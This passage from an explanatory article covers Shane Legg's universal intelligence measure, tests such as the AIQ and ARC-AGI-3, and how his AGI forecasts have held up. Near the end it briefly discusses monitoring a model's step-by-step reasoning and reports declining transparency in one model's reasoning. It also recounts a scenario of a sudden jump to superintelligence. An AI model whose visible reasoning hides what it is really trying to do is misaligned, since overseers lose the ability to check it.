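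Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted an interactive test but thought Legg and Hutter's weights put too much emphasis on trivial environments. By their estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95% of the weight. A genius who was careless in simple environments would therefore score badly. The estimate doesn't apply directly to the AIQ, where programs of ten symbols or fewer make up almost 40% of the environments and a significant share have 20 symbols or more. But the frequency counter's good score at the summit suggests that the AIQ has a milder form of the same problem.

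Their alternative, the anytime test, adapts to the agent's level. The tester can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test uses only environments where the agent can affect its rewards at every point, which excludes those that give the same rewards whatever it does.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to a Q-learning program. The player moves between connected cells on a screen. Two figures, Good and Evil, move around in repeating patterns and leave positive and negative rewards behind them. The player has to work out which is which and where Good will go next. The symbols had no familiar meaning, as a skull and crossbones would, so people couldn't rely on what they already knew. There were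 seven exercises, with three to nine cells each, and 350 moves in all.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the people averaged 0.237 and the Q-learning program 0.259, a difference well within chance. Both scored lower when the patterns were more complex. The researchers had given the program an advantage by trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of this kind beforehand. A sample of 20 people is also too small to rule out a modest difference either way. The researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was not general enough.

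They put much of the blame on the universal distribution, which makes simple environments more likely. It produces very simple patterns and leaves little room for social skills or for building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness instead blame the particular environments, because the simple random patterns in them suit algorithms better than people, and because the researchers did not sample the environments from a universal machine. Nobody has settled the dispute with a proper human trial of the AIQ.

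Legg and Hutter had allowed that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If they were right, the result doesn't count against their definition, but it is a problem for the graph Legg wanted. On a scale where an algorithm from 1989 ties with university staff, the curve for machines would have reached human level long before any machine could do most of what people do.

### How researchers measure progress now

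Legg's more recent work on measurement uses human performance as the standard. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper he co-wrote, rates a system separately on performance, generality and autonomy, and its abstract compares the result to the levels used for self-driving cars. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) sets out the six performance levels, which run from no AI at level 0 to level 5, where a system outperforms everyone. Deep Blue is at level 4, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but only as a narrow system. The scheme records both its skill and its narrowness, which universal intelligence would combine into one very low number.

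*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), with Legg as last author, starts from much the same complaint as his talk, that the field has no clear framework for measuring progress. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

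For each faculty, testers would give an AI system a range of tasks that it can't have seen in training. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also note that many good existing tests are public, so models may have trained on the answers.

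In the grid from Legg's talk, this approach is "human, external", while the AIQ was "ideal, external". Like Υ and the AIQ, the framework measures what a system achieves and not how it works, but it keeps none of their other distinctive features, such as a reference machine or weighting by simplicity. Learning from rewards, the whole setting of the AIQ, is now one of six kinds of learning within one of the ten faculties. A profile avoids adding up unlike abilities, but it has the ceiling that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid in 2007, because a percentile can't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample.

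Other researchers still produce a single score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts human psychological tests in ten areas, on a scale where 100% would match a well-educated adult. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Those scores give two points on the kind of graph Legg wanted, although OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Burnell and colleagues object that existing tests of this kind don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

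The closest modern counterpart to the AIQ is probably ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments without instructions and must work out the goal. Its designers build the environments instead of drawing them at random. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The agent in such a test is therefore the model together with the software around it. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend testing whole systems, though they admit this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

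Work outside DeepMind also builds directly on the theory behind the AIQ. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tests leading AI models on compression and prediction problems of increasing complexity and avoids questions based on human knowledge, much as the C-test did.

Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, goes back to easy tasks. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced it on 24 November 2026 with 544 prompts. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that it checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, and that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that models still fail. Universal intelligence also gives simple tasks the most weight, but it defines a simple task as one that a short program can generate,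 whereas the benchmark uses tasks that people find easy.

Υ now appears mainly in DeepMind's thinking about machines beyond human level, where comparisons with individual people no longer help. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the ability of a median person, and they require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They don't calculate Υ for any system. They expect real systems to progress unevenly from task to task, even though the theoretical measure rises smoothly with computing power.

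## When did Legg expect human-level AI, and how has the forecast held up?

Since 1999, Legg had predicted that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025, and he reviewed the prediction every year on his blog. In December 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he replaced the single date with probabilities. He did not base these forecasts on the AIQ or any other test.

| Date | Forecast |
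|---|---|
| December 2009 | Most likely year 2025, expected year 2028, 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| End of 2010 | Unchanged: a log-normal distribution with mode 2025 and mean 2028 |
| 2011, written interview | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| End of 2011 | Unchanged from 2010, barring something like a nuclear war |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028, for "minimal AGI" |
| September 2026 | Unchanged from 2025 |

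The year 2028 appears in every row, but it is the mean in the blog posts and the median in the interview and the recent statements. The mean is the average of the possible arrival years, weighted by probability. The median is the year by which the chance of human-level AI reaches 50%.

### Working out the distribution

A log-normal distribution rises steeply to a peak, the mode, and then falls slowly. It suits a waiting time, which can't be negative but may be very long. The long tail makes the median later than the mode, and the mean later still.

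Legg did not say when his curve starts. If the count begins at the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years and the mean is 18. For a log-normal distribution with parameters μ and σ, this gives

mode = e^(μ − σ²) = 15

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median, e^μ, is then 16.9 years, which falls near the end of 2026. The curve gives AGI about a 57% chance of arriving by the start of 2028 and 63% by the end of that year.

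Cutting 5% from each end of the curve leaves a 90% range from about mid-2019 to early 2040, later at both ends than Legg's 2018 to 2036. But the shortest 90% range on the curve runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, which is close to Legg's, and he may have meant that kind.

The interview's figures are harder to reconcile with the blog's, because the two distributions, both in print in 2011, are roughly the same in the middle but differ in both tails. An interviewer who was emailing AI experts about risk asked Legg for three dates, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. His answers put the chance of AGI at at least 10% by the end of 2018 and 90% by 2050. The blog's curve is still below 4% at the end of 2018 and reaches 90% in mid-2036. The interview's three dates fit a different log-normal curve almost perfectly, with a median of 18 years and a σ of about 0.63.

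### Why 2025?

Legg's first reason was the growth of computing. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years on LINPACK, a standard test that involves solving large sets of linear equations. If the trend continued, they would reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. A desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already manage about 10^13. Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to AGI, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would still help with that search and make inefficient algorithms usable.

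His second reason came from a year he spent among neuroscientists. They had evidence that the brain uses temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a learner repeatedly corrects its estimate of future reward using the estimate it makes a moment later. Q-learning, which Legg later ran through the AIQ, belongs to the same family. The brain also seemed to switch between planning with a model of the world and acting without one. Legg took the presence of reinforcement learning in the brain as a good hint that it was relevant to AGI, contrary to what people had told him for years. He argued that each such hint narrows the range of designs researchers have to search.

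Legg called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, the "really tough nut to crack". He doubted that the neuroscientists studying it would help much with AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years, from methods such as deep belief networks. These are an early kind of many-layered neural network that can generate data resembling its training examples.

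The forecast depended heavily on this guess, and Legg had no trend line to support it. The guess was broadly right. Large language models, which are many-layered networks that learn to generate text, now do much of what he wanted from an artificial cortex, although their design differs from the methods he listed.

### Was the range too narrow?

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected in the comments on the post. He asked whether most people with similar ability and knowledge would give similar dates. He doubted they would, in which case Legg could be 90% confident in an 18-year window only if he could explain why the others were wrong.

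Legg replied that very few people followed all three of theoretical neuroscience, its use for AGI and the growth of computing. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted this was quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT with expertise in both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He added that cognitive science seemed shaky to him and closer to philosophy, but conceded that he hadn't seen much of it.

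Shulman made the stronger case in this exchange. Legg explained why his own circle agreed with him but gave little reason to discount everyone outside it. Opinion outside his circle was different. In one survey, 26 contributors to an American volume on emerging technologies gave a median date of 2085 for AI equivalent to the human brain. Legg's answers in the 2011 interview are easier to defend because they have a much wider spread.

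*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives a more general reason for caution. It examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away. Legg's dates of 2025 and 2028 were within that range in 2010, at 15 and 18 years away. But he had not kept moving his date back, as a forecaster who always expects AI in twenty years would. He had held to 2025 since 1999, when it was 26 years away.

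### The risks Legg attached to the dates

Legg closed his 2009 talk at Birkbeck with a "Halloween scenario" of what might go wrong if the forecast came true. According to Wood, the scenario assumed that desktop computers in the early 2020s would run at a petaflop, or 10^15 operations per second. It also assumed that researchers would by then have powerful algorithms that explained and replicated deep belief networks, and would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

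Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. An almost human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent when moved to one of these machines, with unpredictable results. There would be no practical theory of Friendly AI, meaning AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

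The weak step is assuming that a thousand times more computing power would turn a nearly human-level machine into a superhuman one. In the 2011 interview, Legg was less sure of this. He thought the people who understood a human-level machine were more likely than the machine itself to scale it up. He thought the machine might then improve itself very quickly, or might be unable to because even the best algorithms might gain little from extra computing power.

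The interviewer also asked how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction. Legg expected humanity to die out eventually, probably with technology playing a part. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anybody had a good estimate. By then he had spent a year trying to build human-level AI himself. He ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He thought too few people were aware of it, but he also feared an arms race if companies or governments began to panic in secret.

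### The side predictions

Legg's estimate of 10^18 operations per second by 2020 was about two years early. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest computer at the end of 2020, ran LINPACK at 0.44 × 10^18, and the American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. The leading machines of 2025 were still below 2 × 10^18, so reaching 10^20 before 2030 looks unlikely on LINPACK.

Since 2024, however, AI companies have built clusters of 100,000 graphics chips, each with a combined peak speed of around 10^20 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. So although Legg's trend overestimated speeds on the test he chose, it underestimated the speed of the machines that matter most to AI. The clusters also count against his view that computing power was no longer the obstacle, since companies would hardly pay for them if better algorithms were enough.

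Desktop computers improved more slowly than in the Halloween scenario. A top graphics card of 2022 reached a little under a tenth of a petaflop in the 32-bit arithmetic that Legg used for his desktop figure.

At the end of 2011 Legg added a prediction that he would see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned some version of each ability, but no single system combined them.

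The closest match was Gato, which Legg's company DeepMind introduced in 2022. This single neural network played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It didn't process sound, and it generally needed further training for unfamiliar tasks. Gato therefore fulfilled most of the prediction, but not all of it, a little over two years later than predicted.

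The prediction about Friendly AI has held up best. In December 2025 Legg still regarded the problem of building ethical reasoning into AI as unsolved. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he favoured a method he calls "system two safety", in which the AI reasons through an ethical problem step by step and people monitor the reasoning. He cautioned that someone has to check whether the visible reasoning reflects what the system is really trying to do.

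Nine months later, two of his colleagues, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, thought the method was becoming less effective. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, they saw a worrying decline in the transparency of reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September.

### Minimal AGI and its test

Legg had also given a date of around 2028 in an earlier interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. On the 2025 podcast, the host, mathematician Hannah Fry, asked whether he still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50-50. He said yes, and that anyone could see the prediction on his blog from 2009. The blog does give 2028, but as a mean, and the 50% figure comes from the 2011 interview.

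Legg's repeated estimate of a 50% chance by the end of 2028 is higher than his 2009 curve would now give. The curve put about 43% of the probability before mid-December 2025, when in Legg's view AGI had not yet arrived, and another 20% between then and the end of 2028. Dividing that 20% by the remaining 57% gives a chance of about 35%. By staying at 50%, Legg was either implicitly saying that AI had been advancing faster than his old forecast implied or repeating a familiar figure without updating it.

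Legg has also become more precise about what he is forecasting. In 2009 he wrote only of "roughly human level AGI". He now forecasts "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. He argues that a lower bar would include systems that fail at things almost anyone can do, and that a much higher one would exclude many people. "Full AGI", which he expects three to six years after minimal AGI, would cover everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. He has tried several times to define superintelligence, the stage beyond full AGI, and found a significant problem with every attempt.

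His proposed test for minimal AGI has two stages:

1. Give the system a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, for which testers know how people typically perform. One failure is enough to fail the test.
2. If it passes, give a team a month or two to find something cognitive that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system. If it finds nothing, the system counts as minimal AGI for practical purposes.

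This is very different from universal intelligence, because success in some environments no longer makes up for failure in others. The 2026 framework of ten faculties that Legg co-wrote could supply much of the first stage. The second stage addresses the problem that developers can train a system to pass any fixed test.

The test may be stricter than the definition suggests. Many people can do each task, but few can do them all, and a team with two months to test a particular person would probably find a task that person can't do. A machine that passed would therefore be more reliable across the tasks than a typical human.

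Legg said the AI systems of late 2025 were poor at continual learning, which means gradually picking up skills as a new employee does in the first months of a job. He said they also struggled to reason about pictures, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away, or counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these faults. He thought some needed particular kinds of data and others needed new designs, such as a memory for recent events that the system later trains into its main model. He guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, though it might take one or five.

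### Has it already happened?

Some industry leaders think AGI arrived in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, as saying that AGI has arrived. It notes that neither gave a definition or a test. If they are right, AGI arrived about three months before the median of Legg's 2009 forecast.

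凤凰网 reports that Legg thought it too early to declare AGI and kept his estimate of a 50% chance by 2028. He did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. He now rejects the claim that it has come, but he has a stated test for AGI, which Brockman and Huang did not offer.

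The best evidence for Brockman's position comes from mathematics and unfamiliar games. According to AGI Society, OpenAI has disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it.

A result like this falls under Legg's "full AGI", which he expected to come years after the minimal kind. Machines have achieved some extraordinary feats before mastering all ordinary tasks. Legg partly anticipated this, since he expected uneven progress, with machines reaching and then exceeding a professional level in mathematics early on.

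In 2011, an interviewer asked Legg what milestone would suggest that human-level AI was within five years. He answered that we would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one to another. A relevant result comes from ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments described earlier, where Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

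That seems to meet the first half of the milestone, but the second half is doubtful. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, points out that Astra invents useful notation in a new environment and then discards it, so nothing accumulates from task to task. This resembles the failure of continual learning that Legg described the year before.

Reliability is another gap. According to the same analysis, GPT-6 can complete 12-hour tasks alone with a 50% success rate, but only 70-minute tasks with an 80% success rate. The analysis also describes a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, and the shop lost $62,000 in four months. Legg's second-stage team would look for ordinary competence such as paying the rent on time, though a single shop is weak evidence and many human shopkeepers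 lose money too. Astra also scores lower on practical computer work than on mathematics. AGI Society lists its results as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 41.4% on AutomationBench, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems.
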